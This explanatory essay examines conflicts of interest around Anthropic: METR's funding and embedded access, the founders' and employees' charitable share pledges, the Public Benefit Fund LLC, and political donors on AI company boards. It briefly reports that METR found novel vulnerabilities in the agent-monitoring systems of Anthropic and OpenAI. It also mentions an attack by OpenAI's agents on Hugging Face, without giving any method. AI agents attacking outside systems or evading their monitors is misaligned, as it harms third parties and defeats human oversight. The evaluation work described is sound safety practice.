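No one has shown that a funder softened a METR report. But a funder can create bias without altering reports, by choosing evaluators who already share its outlook. That bias might still be visible in METR's published work if METR treated Anthropic more gently than its rivals.

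Some of that work is unwelcome to Anthropic. In May 2026, METR published its review of a section of Anthropic's February risk report, in which the company argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR wrote an original review, then updated it to account for expected changes to the report. The updated version, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (METR, 2026), still found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. However, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz summed up one METR review as questioning the company's method but affirming that the risk was low.

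METR's most comparable tests at two companies were of the systems that watch for misbehaviour by AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's monitoring systems and reported "several novel vulnerabilities" in March 2026. In October, METR reported "a number of novel vulnerabilities" at OpenAI after another three-week test. The results sound alike, but two people carried out the second test, one of them from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, and they did so seven months later, when they may have had better tools.

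Most of METR's other reports have no such counterpart. Between October 2025 and early November 2026, it published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. The nearest equivalent for OpenAI was a review of how the company had tested gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download. METR also investigated the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and any report on that attack was bound to be unflattering. A count of harsh findings would therefore reflect what each company published, what access it gave METR and what went wrong there, as well as any bias at METR.

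Detecting bias would take many reports, even if they were well matched. Suppose METR reviewed Anthropic and OpenAI on five matched questions, the companies were equally safe, and METR had no bias. By chance, it would be harsher on OpenAI in all five about 3% of the time, and in at least four about 19% of the time. Anything short of five out of five would therefore be little evidence of bias, and even five out of five might be accurate reporting if OpenAI were less safe.

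A fairer test would apply the same questions to several companies and ask outside experts to grade the evidence with the companies' names removed. METR's Frontier Risk Report, a pilot assessment in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, would be a good place to start. The test could reveal favouritism between companies, but not whether METR was too lenient with all of them or had avoided a question.

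No comparison could test Bass's full theory, because he can make it fit whatever METR finds. If METR reassures the public about Anthropic, he can call that protection for the shares, and if it raises an alarm, he can call that marketing for the next round of evaluators. METR's findings therefore can't support his theory, though the financial connections he describes may still deserve attention.

There is less evidence about journalism. Tarbell publishes Transformer, which has reported the accusation that Coefficient refused to fund a campaign group in order to serve Anthropic. That is weak evidence against the idea that its funder controls what it prints, but we can't tell from one article which stories its editors never commissioned.

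### Evaluators inside the company

Amodei's plan made METR's independence matter more. In the passage Gyges quotes, Amodei calls for evaluators with ongoing, "employee-like" access, who would check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. He compares them to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. METR had previously said, in an excerpt that *Clarifying METR's auditing role* reproduces, that people should not think of it as having "audited" GPT-4 or Claude, and that it had not meant to claim to provide meaningful oversight.

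Gyges objects that Anthropic can end METR's access, whereas a bank can't dismiss its government supervisor. He adds that METR has only about 35 employees, and quotes its disclosure that some have "strong social ties" to staff at AI companies. Former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind work at METR, according to El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic*. David Sacks, a technology adviser to the Trump administration, has criticised METR's ties to people and investors connected with Anthropic.

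Anthropic went ahead anyway, announcing on 15 October that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access broadly similar to that of its own risk assessors. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that METR can publish without the company's approval, apart from limited redactions of material such as customer data and details of model design. This answers part of Gyges' objection, because METR could publish its findings even if Anthropic then ended its access. But Protos describes the agreement as lasting eight weeks, and METR would have a reason to soften its criticism if it hoped for a renewal.

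Anthropic named Accenture, a consulting firm that it will pay directly, to the scheme on 18 September, before METR joined. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, and that Accenture is already the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code. These ties are a much more direct conflict of interest than anything Bass alleges about METR. Anthropic said that the money should come from pooled or government sources, but that neither yet existed. According to Transformer, Anthropic's safety policy of February 2026 requires the outside bodies that review its safety claims to have no financial interest in the company, and it is hard to see how Accenture would meet that standard.

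### Ways to weaken the link

Disclosure is the easiest remedy. When Transformer wrote about Anthropic employees' plans to give away their wealth, it mentioned Coefficient and stated there that Coefficient was its primary funder. It did the same for two smaller donors to Tarbell. A fuller notice would add that Coefficient's biggest funder moved Anthropic shares into his foundation, since readers need to know this to see why the funding matters. METR promises that its assessments will disclose any relevant conflict it has not been able to remove. It could also disclose how much of its budget comes from donors who own shares in the company being assessed.

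Epoch AI, a research group that also evaluates models, accepts money from AI companies. Its *Support us* page names its clients, including xAI for model evaluations and Anthropic for a small pilot of a new benchmark. Readers can see who paid for what, but a client still has more power over an evaluator than a company that pays it nothing does.

Having several funders protects an evaluator if one of them leaves in anger. This protection is weaker when the funders own shares in the same company, because a fall in the share price can shrink all their budgets at once. METR would gain more from one large donor with no AI investments than from several early backers of Anthropic.

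Moskovitz and Tuna could also stay out of decisions about grants to groups that assess Anthropic. This would not be enough by itself, because the other board members must still look after an endowment that contains the shares. A stronger safeguard would be for the foundation to give several years' money in advance to a separate fund whose trustees had no stake in AI companies and chose the grants themselves. The foundation could not then punish a harsh report by withholding the next payment.

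Public money already supports some of METR's work, through the AI Security Institute and a contract with the European AI Office. A government could also charge AI companies a compulsory fee. US national banks pay for their federal supervision through such fees, and they can't withhold them because they dislike an examiner's findings. But governments have their own interests. They want AI companies to invest in their countries, and they buy the companies' products. A new administration may also cut an evaluator's budget for political reasons.

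If Good Ventures owns the shares, selling them would end its financial interest in what evaluators and journalists publish about Anthropic. METR would still have donors with other ties to Anthropic and would still need the company's permission to work inside it.

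## Company and employee shares set aside for charity at Anthropic

Moskovitz's stake is small next to the stock that Anthropic and its people have promised to give away. The company puts the total at roughly 20% of its shares, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*. The total combines a pledge by the seven co-founders, a programme in which the company matches employees' gifts, and the Public Benefit Fund, which Anthropic announced on 18 October 2026, eight days before the date of its public prospectus.

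### The co-founders' pledge

Each co-founder has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic equity. Vedomosti's *Anthropic идет на биржу* (2026) puts each co-founder's holding at about 232 to 245 million Class A shares, so each pledge covers about 186 to 196 million shares. At the $83 offer price, each pledge is worth $15.4 billion to $16.3 billion, and all seven are worth $108 billion to $114 billion. That is roughly triple the $37.8 billion that Transformer estimated earlier in 2026, when private investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion, although no founder has promised more since.

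News reports describe a promise by the founders but mention no contract that binds them to it. If there is none, a founder could change their mind, and probably nobody could sue. American courts sometimes enforce a promise to a charity, usually when the charity has already spent money in reliance on it, but a founder who has not named a charity has given no specific charity grounds to complain. The founders' main incentive to keep the promise is probably their reputation.

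It is also unclear what the 80% applies to. The Straits Times describes it as a share of the founders' equity, and Business Standard's *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to new 'public benefit' fund* (2026) as a share of their wealth. According to Vedomosti, all seven planned to sell some shares in the offering. Most of the cash from those sales should also go to charity if the pledge covers their wealth, but if it covers only the shares they still own, a founder could shrink it by selling first.

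Press reports of the pledge give no deadline, so a founder might honour it decades from now or in a will. Founders also have a tax reason to give slowly, because the law limits how much of each year's income a donor can offset with gifts.

Anthropic's founders would give up most of their wealth under the pledge but very little of their control, because their joint company casts 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters however few shares they own. At most companies, a founder who gave away four-fifths of their stock would lose most of their votes.

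### Employee gifts and the company's match

When Anthropic employees pledge shares to charities of their choice, the company adds three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving employees and one for each pledged by newer employees, according to UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, which relays a TechCrunch article. Business Standard reports that about half of Anthropic's employees take part in the matching programme.

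Employees who pledge shares keep control of them until they transfer them. UA.News cautions that the final amount donated depends on whether employees carry out their commitments, so they must still own at least some of the pledged stock. Some of the shares may go to donor-advised funds, where employees would still recommend the grants and the money could remain for years before a working charity received any.

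Anthropic has reserved more than 550 million shares to match pledges that employees made before 30 September 2026. TechCrunch estimated that the employees' pledges were worth about $23 billion and the company's match about $53 billion. Those estimates assume a share price of about $95, which implies that employees have pledged roughly 240 million shares. At the offer price, the pledges would be worth about $20 billion and the match about $46 billion.

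The company's contribution is about 2.3 times the employees'. If the company matches each pledged share with either three shares or one, about 65% of the pledged stock must come from people on the 3-to-1 terms, so most of this money will probably follow the preferences of staff who joined when Anthropic was smaller. By Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, the company had about 5,300 employees at the end of September. If half of them made all these pledges, they pledged an average of about $7.6 million each at the offer price, although a few very large holdings could account for much of that.

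The company's match is probably more binding than the founders' pledge, because Anthropic has made specific promises to specific people and set shares aside to keep them. Someone who gave away stock because of a promised match would have a much better legal claim than a charity hoping for part of a founder's fortune. But the match depends on the employee giving first, so an employee who backs out also cancels the company's contribution.

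### The Public Benefit Fund

In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), Anthropic committed 5% of its shares to the Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholders' approval, so the fund doesn't depend on any individual's gift. According to UA.News, the fund received nearly 850 million shares. At the offer price, 850 million shares are worth about $70.6 billion.

The board may add another 2% of the shares to the fund for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline. UA.News gives the offer price as the baseline, which puts the first addition at a share price of $124.50. That is 12% above the opening price of $111.50 and 31% above the $95 price that TechCrunch used.

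The later steps depend on whether "every 50% increase" means a rise of half the original $83 or half the price at the previous step. The table shows both readings, assuming that Anthropic has 17 billion shares in total, that the board makes every addition and that the fund sells nothing.

| Step | Price if each step adds half of $83 | Price if the steps compound | Fund's share of the company | Fund's value |
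|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $83.00 | $83.00 | 5% | $71 billion |
| 1 | $124.50 | $124.50 | 7% | $148 billion |
| 2 | $166.00 | $186.75 | 9% | $254 billion or $286 billion |
| 3 | $207.50 | $280.13 | 11% | $388 billion or $524 billion |

Only the first 5% is a commitment. The board decides whether to add more, so it could add nothing even if the price passes every step and still keep to the announced terms.

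Even that 5% costs other shareholders almost nothing at first. A company does not get richer by owning its own stock, and accountants leave out shares that a wholly owned subsidiary holds in its parent when counting shares outstanding. Other shareholders bear the cost when the fund sells shares or gives them away, which has the same effect on them as if Anthropic had issued new shares and donated the proceeds. The fund is therefore closer to permission to spend up to 850 million shares on public purposes than to a pot of money. Jay Ritter, who studies stock market listings at the University of Florida, told the Associated Press that donations might also come from future dividends (Boston 25 News, *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*). But a dividend that Anthropic paid to its own fund would only move cash around inside the company.

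With the fund included, the separate promises come close to the 20% that Anthropic claims.

| Promise | Shares | Part of 17 billion | Value at $83 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-founders' pledge | 1.30–1.37 billion | 7.6–8.1% | $108–114 billion |
| Employees' pledges | About 240 million | 1.4% | $20 billion |
| Company match | 550 million | 3.2% | $46 billion |
| Public Benefit Fund | 850 million | 5% | $71 billion |
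| Total | About 3 billion | 17–18% | $244–250 billion |

Pledges that employees made after 30 September and generous rounding could each explain part of the gap. The co-founders' pledge is the largest item and probably the hardest to enforce.

### Why it matters that the company owns the fund

The fund is a limited liability company (LLC) owned solely by Anthropic. Rich individuals have used LLCs for their giving before. Boston 25 News contrasts Mark Zuckerberg, who used an LLC, with Bill Gates and Michael Dell, who set up private foundations. But Zuckerberg was spending his own money, whereas Anthropic's fund belongs to a company with outside shareholders and products to sell.

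An independent charity has its own board, which must put the charity's purpose ahead of its donor's wishes. Once the charity owns the shares, the donor can't take them back. Anthropic's directors and managers ultimately control the fund, even if they appoint someone else to run it. Unless they bind themselves further, they can replace that person or change the fund's rules. A private foundation with $70.6 billion of investments would also have to pay out about $3.5 billion a year, whereas the fund has no minimum payout.

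By choosing an LLC, Anthropic gives up an immediate tax deduction. It can claim a deduction only when the shares reach a public charity, according to Boston 25 News. This is probably a small loss, because a US company can generally deduct gifts only up to 10% of its taxable income in a year. With a hypothetical taxable income of $10 billion, Anthropic could deduct at most $1 billion. Anthropic also doesn't need a charity's tax exemption to sell the stock, because a company owes no tax on money it receives for its own shares.

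A private foundation must publish an annual return that lists its grants and what it pays its managers, but an LLC files nothing comparable. Anthropic must tell its shareholders anything about the fund that is important to them as investors, but a $20 million grant to a research group would hardly matter to investors in a company worth more than $1 trillion. Anthropic plans to publish a report on its public benefit, according to The Straits Times, and could list the fund's grants there.

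Enforcement is weaker still. A state attorney general can sue a charity's managers for misusing its assets, but cannot use that power against an ordinary company that decides to give less than it once intended. Anthropic shareholders who own enough stock can sue over how the directors balance profit against the public benefit, but most shareholders would gain if the fund gave away less. Investors who bought in the offering could claim that the company had misled them about the fund, but they would need to show a loss, and a broken promise to give away 5% of the company would, if anything, raise the share price. The most likely plaintiff might be a charity that owns Anthropic shares.

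If another company bought Anthropic, the fund could lose its only asset and belong to the buyer, unless Anthropic had written in some protection. Merger agreements usually cancel, without payment, any shares held by the target company or its wholly owned subsidiaries. An independent charity would receive the same price per share as other holders of the same class.

Anthropic also says that none of the stock in the fund will pay for lobbying or political giving, in the US or abroad. This addresses the worry that a company could use a charitable fund to win favorable laws. The restriction applies only to the fund, so Anthropic can still lobby with its ordinary revenue. If the fund pays for research that the company would otherwise have paid for, it frees up company money for lobbying. A grant to a think tank whose work shapes AI policy would not normally count as lobbying, so the restriction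 would not normally cover it.

### What giving does to the givers' incentives

A founder who honours the pledge still has about $4 billion at the offer price, which is more than most people could spend. If personal wealth would distort a founder's judgement, that is enough to do it. The 80% they pledged also still matters to them. If Dario Amodei holds his 245 million shares and the price rises by $10, he has $490 million more to keep and nearly $2 billion more to give away.

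The second sum may be the stronger motive. People benefit less from each extra million they spend on themselves, but a donor who wants to cure diseases or make AI safer can always find a use for more. Such a donor can also feel good about wanting the share price to rise. Unlike Moskovitz, the founders run the company, so they can act on that wish when they set a release date.

Matching increases the effect for employees. If a longer-serving employee pledges 1,000 shares, worth $83,000 at the offer price, the match brings the total going to causes the employee has chosen to 4,000 shares. A $10 rise in the share price before the recipients sell would add $40,000 to those gifts, while the employee would have gained only $10,000 by keeping the shares. Pledging also gives employees some power inside the company, because their Class E votes on certain special matters depend largely on how many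 shares they have pledged to charity, according to Mowshowitz.

Still, someone who plans to give billions to AI safety presumably doesn't want to cause a disaster to earn them, and a pledge may attract staff who care about more than pay. This is a good argument against comparing the founders to ordinary profit-seekers. The argument is weaker for smaller decisions, such as whether to test a model for another month, where the danger is uncertain and the extra money for good causes is easy to imagine.

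The fund gives Anthropic's board one more reason to favour growth. Suppose a faster launch would add $100 billion to the company's value. The fund's stake would gain about $5 billion, and all the promised shares together about $17 billion. Directors who are supposed to balance profit against the public benefit could then count some of that profit as a public benefit too. Anthropic presents this link as an advantage, because a larger share of the company can go to the public good as it grows. But the directors' balancing duty matters most when growth might harm the public.

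### What recipients stand to gain

Charities that expect Anthropic money have a reason to want the company to do well before any of it arrives. Jeff Kaufman, a director at the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, argued in December 2025 that if the charities he supports were about to receive a great deal of Anthropic money, his own donations would do more good sooner. Charities can similarly hire staff based on money they expect, as some did with grants promised by Sam Bankman-Fried's foundation before FTX collapsed. Kaufman told Transformer that gifts of honestly earned stock would not face the legal demands for repayment that followed FTX's collapse. But a charity that had hired too many people would still suffer if Anthropic's share price halved.

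The interest matters most for groups that study or criticise Anthropic. TechCrunch's interviews suggested that much of the employees' money would go to AI safety research and to organisations associated with effective altruism. Holden Karnofsky, who led work on Anthropic's safety policy, acknowledged that employees "could be a major source of donations" for nonprofits that might review the company from outside. A reviewer could refuse the money, as METR does, but in a small field that might mean turning away much of the available funding.

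Economists may face the same problem. Anthropic gives the labour market as its example of what the fund could work on, and had already committed $200 million to studying and addressing AI's effects there. UA.News describes this as the fund's first commitment, but Anthropic's announcement presents it as earlier and separate. Either way, Anthropic would be paying for research into how many workers its own products may displace. At the offer price, $200 million is about 0.3% of the fund, so far more funding could follow.

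### Objections to the fund

David Sacks, the former Trump adviser who has also criticised METR, wrote on X in response to the announcement, "You've put 20% of your equity in an LLC", and added that it "remains to be seen" whether this would serve the public (quoted in Asianet Newsable). The LLC gets 5%, and the 20% also includes the founders' and employees' pledges, which go elsewhere. Even with the correct figure, his doubt is hard to dismiss while so much about the fund's governance is undecided.

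Vijar Kohli, a software investor, objected that Anthropic was diluting other shareholders' votes and giving a proxy to whoever ran the fund. He appears to be wrong about the proxy. Mowshowitz explains that the fund holds Class N shares, which carry no vote and become voting Class A shares only when the fund sells them. Delaware law also generally stops a company from voting its own stock through a corporation it controls. Kohli is right that other shareholders' votes will be diluted, but only later, when the shares reach outsiders.

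Elon Musk, who runs the rival AI company xAI, recommended that Anthropic give the shares directly to the public and said he would do this himself. His proposal has the advantage of taking the choice of causes away from Anthropic, but it would spread the money thinly. At the offer price, the original 850 million shares are worth about $260 for each adult in the US, or less than $9 for each person in the world. Anthropic has not ruled out something similar, since it says the fund might make "direct distributions to specific populations".

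That possibility is the company's best argument for using an LLC. Anthropic says the form lets it move between different kinds of giving, and Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, agrees that an LLC can make payments to individuals that a charity could not. Charities do give cash to people in need, but their rules would make it difficult to pay everyone in an industry that AI had disrupted, rich and poor alike. Mittendorf also thinks it is harder to say how the public benefits when the money doesn't go to recognised charities, and he regards the announcement as "more of an intention to do things in the future" than a gift.

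Phil Buchanan, who heads the Center for Effective Philanthropy, welcomed the commitment but warned against the "arrogance" of earlier technology barons who thought that success in business had taught them how to give. He recommended supporting effective nonprofits that already exist. In a second Associated Press report, Cornell University professor Sarah Kreps raised a related concern about AI companies in general, suggesting that people immersed in Silicon Valley may not ask the right questions about what counts as a public benefit. Both concerns are especially relevant to a fund whose owner also makes the technology that the fund is supposed to help people cope with.

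Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a frequent critic of AI companies, accused Anthropic of seeking public favour while "still holding control and resisting disclosure". In October, the company promised more details of the fund's structure and governance in the coming months. Anthropic could meet much of his objection while keeping the LLC by publishing every grant, setting a minimum yearly payout and letting people outside the company choose the recipients. To stop a later board from undoing those rules, it would have to transfer the shares to an independent charity or give an outside body the power to block changes.

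## Board seats held by political donors and charitable funders

Anthropic's directors ultimately control the fund that will spend the company's charitable shares, and one of them, Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, is among the largest political donors in the US. Hastings joined the board on 28 May 2025 after the Long-Term Benefit Trust chose him. He is now the lead independent director, according to a Reuters report carried by KSL. At most companies, the lead independent director runs the meetings that managers don't attend and passes the outside directors' concerns to the chair.

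His politics have contributed to suspicion that Anthropic favours the Democrats, as a large gift by OpenAI's president to a pro-Trump committee has to suspicion that OpenAI favours the Republicans.

### Reed Hastings' gifts and shares

When Anthropic announced the appointment, the trust's chair, Buddy Shah, cited Hastings' leadership experience, his philanthropy and his commitment to dealing with AI's effects on society. The announcement did not mention his political giving. Hastings had led Netflix for 25 years and served on the boards of Facebook, Microsoft and Bloomberg. He had recently given $50 million to Bowdoin College for research on how AI will change work, relationships and education.

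The Washington Free Beacon's *After Netflix, What Is Democratic Megadonor Reed Hastings’ Next Move?* reports, based on Federal Election Commission records, that Hastings has given more than $20 million since 2020 to committees that support Democrats or oppose Trump. His wife, Patty Quillin, gave another $5 million.

A copy of the FEC records in SomaliScan's *HASTINGS REED* shows only $14.06 million, almost all of it from 2023 and 2024. The copy lists no activity for 2020 or 2022, both election years. Gifts in those years could explain the gap of about $6 million between the two counts, but the copy isn't enough to confirm the higher one.

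The largest gift in the copy is $6,908,816, dated 13 August 2024. This is probably the donation of about $7 million that the press reported in July. The fact-checking team VERIFY identified the recipient of that donation as the Republican Accountability PAC, a super PAC of anti-Trump Republicans. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but can't give money to candidates or coordinate their spending with them. If the two gifts are the same, about a third of Hastings' federal giving since 2020 went to a Republican group. Most of the other money in the copy went to super PACs that try to elect Democrats to Congress.

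Hastings has also donated in California. He gave $7 million in 2018 to a committee that charter school advocates had set up to support a candidate for governor, and $3 million in 2021 to fight the recall of Governor Gavin Newsom. CalMatters' *Reed Hastings* lists two gifts of $1,500 to state legislators in September 2025, after he joined Anthropic's board. Gifts this small are unlikely to be related to the AI safety bill that the legislature had just passed with Anthropic's support.

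Financial Express lists his personal stake in Anthropic as 9,410 shares, worth about $781,000 at the $83 offer price, which is a tiny part of his fortune of about $5 billion. But a donor-advised fund that he set up told Anthropic it might buy up to $300 million of stock in the offering. If the fund bought that much at the offer price, it had a paper gain of about $103 million when trading opened at $111.50.

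The prospectus does not count the fund's potential purchase as part of Hastings' holding. But he could still recommend the fund's grants, so the purchase would give him much the same charitable interest in the share price as Dustin Moskovitz. Hastings also has a vote on Anthropic's board, which Moskovitz lacks. That combination would be a clearer conflict of interest than anything in Hastings' political record.

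Hastings also chaired Netflix's board for his first year at Anthropic, which created another possible conflict. Los Angeles Times' *Netflix chairman Reed Hastings joins board of AI giant Anthropic* (2025) mentions Hollywood's concerns about AI companies training their models on copyrighted work. His duties to the two companies could therefore have conflicted if Anthropic had made a decision about licensing films or scripts. He left Netflix's board in June 2026, as *Netflix chairman and co-founder to step down from board in June* (Reilly, 2026) had reported in April that he would. He probably kept a financial interest in Netflix after leaving, since the Free Beacon article put his remaining holding at about 21 million shares, worth roughly $2 billion.

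Some people who worry about AI catastrophes criticised the appointment for a different reason. They asked whether Hastings had ever written or spoken about such risks, since choosing directors is the trust's main power over the company. Neither Shah's reasons nor the Bowdoin gift shows that he had. Hastings may have thought hard about the subject in private, but the public case for his appointment concerns jobs, schools and relationships.

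### A former Trump official on the same board

Chris Liddell joined Anthropic's board in February 2026. He had been a deputy chief of staff in Donald Trump's first White House, and before that the chief financial officer of Microsoft and General Motors. In Anthropic's announcement, he said the governance of powerful technologies "matters as much as the technologies themselves". He sits on the board's safety and risk committee with Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis.

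Liddell holds the same number of shares as Hastings, and he and his wife expressed interest in buying up to $3 million more. His political tie is a former job, which creates no financial interest today. Friendships with officials or the hope of another post might still affect his judgement, but Hastings could be influenced in the same way under a future Democratic administration.

His appointment did not protect Anthropic from the president. About two weeks later, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology.

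### Donors and politicians at OpenAI

Reid Hoffman, whose foundation invested in OpenAI in 2019, stayed on its board until March 2023. He gave millions of dollars to Democratic causes in those years, but he left because of his investments. Greylock, the venture capital firm where he was a partner, was backing companies built on OpenAI's technology, and he said that leaving would avoid conflicts between those companies and OpenAI. He had also co-founded Inflection AI, which made a rival chatbot.

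Hoffman was slower to deal with an older conflict, his seat on Microsoft's board. He had been a Microsoft director since 2017, and Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, so for more than three years he owed duties to both OpenAI and its largest investor. His two boards had opposing interests when OpenAI negotiated with Microsoft over computing power or profits.

In July 2024, after he had left OpenAI, Hoffman publicly urged Kamala Harris, whose presidential campaign he was supporting, to replace Lina Khan, the chair of the Federal Trade Commission. The agency was then examining partnerships between large technology companies and AI developers, including Microsoft's with OpenAI. Many investors disliked Khan's merger policy for reasons unrelated to Microsoft, so this doesn't prove that Hoffman was acting for the company, but he was a Microsoft director using his access as a donor to seek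 the removal of an official who was investigating Microsoft.

OpenAI's directors have come from both parties. Will Hurd, a former Republican congressman, joined the board in 2021 and left in 2023 to run for president. Larry Summers, who was Treasury secretary under Bill Clinton, served from late 2023 to late 2025.

OpenAI's president and co-founder, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports Trump, in September 2025, according to press accounts of its FEC filing. That was much more than any of Hastings' gifts. The Brockmans were also among the main funders of Leading the Future, a super PAC that opposes strict state laws on AI. Brockman was not a director at the time. He had chaired the board until November 2023, when it removed him as chair on the day it dismissed Sam Altman. He later returned only as president.

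Brockman has called the gifts personal but has also said they serve OpenAI's mission of benefiting humanity, which makes them harder to treat as purely private. He also owns a large stake in OpenAI, so he gains financially from laws that benefit the company.

| Person | Role at the company | Politics | Other interests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hastings | Anthropic director since May 2025 | Over $20 million since 2020 to Democratic or anti-Trump committees | Few shares; a charitable fund that might buy up to $300 million of stock |
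| Liddell | Anthropic director since February 2026 | Worked in Trump's first White House | Few shares; interest in buying up to $3 million more |
| Hoffman | OpenAI director until March 2023 | Major Democratic donor | Greylock's AI investments; a Microsoft board seat |
| Brockman | OpenAI president, but not a director when he gave | A reported $25 million, with his wife, to a pro-Trump committee | A large stake in OpenAI |

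### Why a political gift is not normally a conflict

The legal tests concern benefits that might sway a director. When Hastings gives $2 million to a super PAC, he becomes poorer and Anthropic's finances don't change. The super PAC is not a party to Anthropic's contracts, and he doesn't own any of it. Under Delaware's section 144, he therefore has no material interest in any Anthropic deal unless the super PAC or someone close to him stands to gain from it.

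Nasdaq's independence rules mostly concern money passing between the company and the director. A director is not independent if the company has paid them more than $120,000 in any 12-month period of the past three years, apart from board fees and a few other exceptions. A director is also not independent if they run an organisation that receives large payments from the company. This second test could apply to a director who managed a political group that Anthropic funded heavily, but not to one who only donated to the group.

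There is a good reason for conflict-of-interest rules to leave out political gifts. Political giving is a lawful way to take part in public life, and a rule against it would mostly exclude people whose views are on record while allowing those with equally strong views who had never donated. It could also exclude people OpenAI and Anthropic want as directors, because both companies look for directors who understand government and often find them among people with a party history.

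Even though the law doesn't address it, a gift might still affect a director's judgement. A person who has spent $20 million trying to defeat a president has shown how much the outcome matters to him. If the board has to decide whether to compromise with that president's administration, he might weigh the drawbacks differently from a director who has never donated.

### Where gifts can affect the company

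The conflict is most direct in lobbying, where a director or executive may be funding a group that asks legislators for different rules than the company does. If OpenAI wanted to support a strict state law, its president's gifts to Leading the Future would work against that effort. When the company and the group want the same rules, the gifts add to the company's influence without appearing in its accounts.

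Campaigns for federal office can't take money from a company's treasury, as PolitiFact explains. Super PACs can, unless the company has a federal contract. The ban on contractors' gifts doesn't cover directors and staff who give their own money, so an executive can personally give to a committee that the company is barred from funding. Officials who award contracts will probably know where the executive works.

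A director's preferences can most easily influence a company's decisions about its own political spending. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit that supports candidates who favour AI safety rules. The nonprofit's money can help decide which party wins a seat. A director who has already spent millions on the same race has an interest in the company's spending there, even if he gains nothing financially.

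Officials may also punish or reward a company because of who sits on its board, so a director's political gift can do harm even when the director behaves perfectly. In April 2026, Trump attacked Hastings on social media and asked what crime he had committed, apparently without offering evidence of one. He was writing about Hastings' departure from Netflix, but Anthropic was already in a dispute with his administration. By October, investors had reason to see Anthropic's relationship with the administration as a business risk. Semafor headlined its report on the company's prospectus *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026).

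Customers can react too. US cancellations of Netflix nearly tripled after Hastings disclosed his gift in support of Harris, according to Fox Business' *Netflix saw highest day of cancellations this year after co-founder's $7M donation*, which cites Bloomberg and the research firm Antenna. False posts claimed that Netflix itself had given the money. In early 2026, campaigners urged people to cancel ChatGPT subscriptions, partly because of Brockman's personal gift to MAGA Inc.

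### Testing the charge of partisan capture

If a party's supporters had captured Anthropic through its board, we would expect the company to have made choices that helped the party at the expense of its mission or shareholders. Its fight with the Trump administration is the most obvious candidate for such a choice. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO* reports that the administration wanted Anthropic to remove restrictions on the use of its models, and that the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk when it refused. The restrictions concerned mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public* quotes government lawyers calling the company an "unacceptable risk to national security" in a March court filing.

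There are better explanations for that fight than the presence of a Democratic donor on the board, though such a donor might well have welcomed it. Anthropic restricted surveillance and weapons uses before Hastings became a director. Dario Amodei had strong views on both subjects, and he had more influence over the negotiations than any outside director. The judge in the California case temporarily blocked the government's measures in late March. She found that they were probably retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism, an explanation that did not depend on anyone's campaign donations.

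Some of Anthropic's other decisions are hard to reconcile with capture by the Democrats. In July 2025, two months after Hastings joined, the company accepted a contract worth up to $200 million from Trump's Pentagon. It later added Liddell to the board, and Amodei went to the White House to discuss the company's Mythos model. The company's $20 million went to Public First Action, which is led by a former Democratic congressman and a former Republican one, and some of the group's first advertisements supported Republican senators.

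Hastings' record at Netflix also counts against the charge. He led that company for decades while giving heavily to Democrats, so he should have found it easier to use its money for politics than he would at Anthropic. But PolitiFact reports that Netflix's political action committee, which can legally give to candidates, last did so in 2018, when it gave Newsom $5,000. In the 2016 elections, the committee split about $30,000 almost evenly between the parties. Netflix could still have favoured Democrats in its lobbying or programmes, which these donation figures don't cover.

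The evidence about OpenAI is also weaker than it looks. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Trump's order against Anthropic, five months after the Brockmans' reported gift. However, OpenAI had already won a Pentagon contract in June 2025, before the gift. The administration had also opposed strict state AI laws before September 2025, so the gift can't have created that policy. The gift might have helped OpenAI keep the administration's goodwill, or made officials more willing to listen to it when a rival fell out of favour. To test this, we would need to compare how officials treated companies with similar products whose leaders gave nothing, but there are too few such companies for the comparison to be convincing.

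Brockman's case also shows why counting the donors on a board can be misleading. He had no vote on the board, but a president who works at the company every day probably affects its policy more than an outside director who attends a few meetings a year. OpenAI reportedly told its staff in February 2026 that the company itself would not give to super PACs, but this does not limit how lawmakers interpret its president's gifts.

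This suggests that critics should look at particular decisions, especially on political spending and lobbying, before they conclude that a donor controls a company. Hastings' and Brockman's politics are still relevant.

### Open Philanthropy's seat at OpenAI

Charitable funders have gained board seats more directly. In 2017, Moskovitz and Tuna made a three-year, $30 million grant to OpenAI on the recommendation of Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. As part of the arrangement, Open Philanthropy's co-founder Holden Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. OpenAI was then purely a nonprofit and had much larger pledges from other donors. Open Philanthropy said at the time that it mainly wanted a chance to influence OpenAI's approach to safety and governance.

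Open Philanthropy held no shares, unlike a venture capital firm with a board seat, so its director had no financial reason to put growth before safety.

Open Philanthropy disclosed the personal ties to OpenAI when it published the grant. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both OpenAI researchers, were also technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Karnofsky was already engaged to Daniela Amodei, who joined OpenAI in 2018 and became an executive there.

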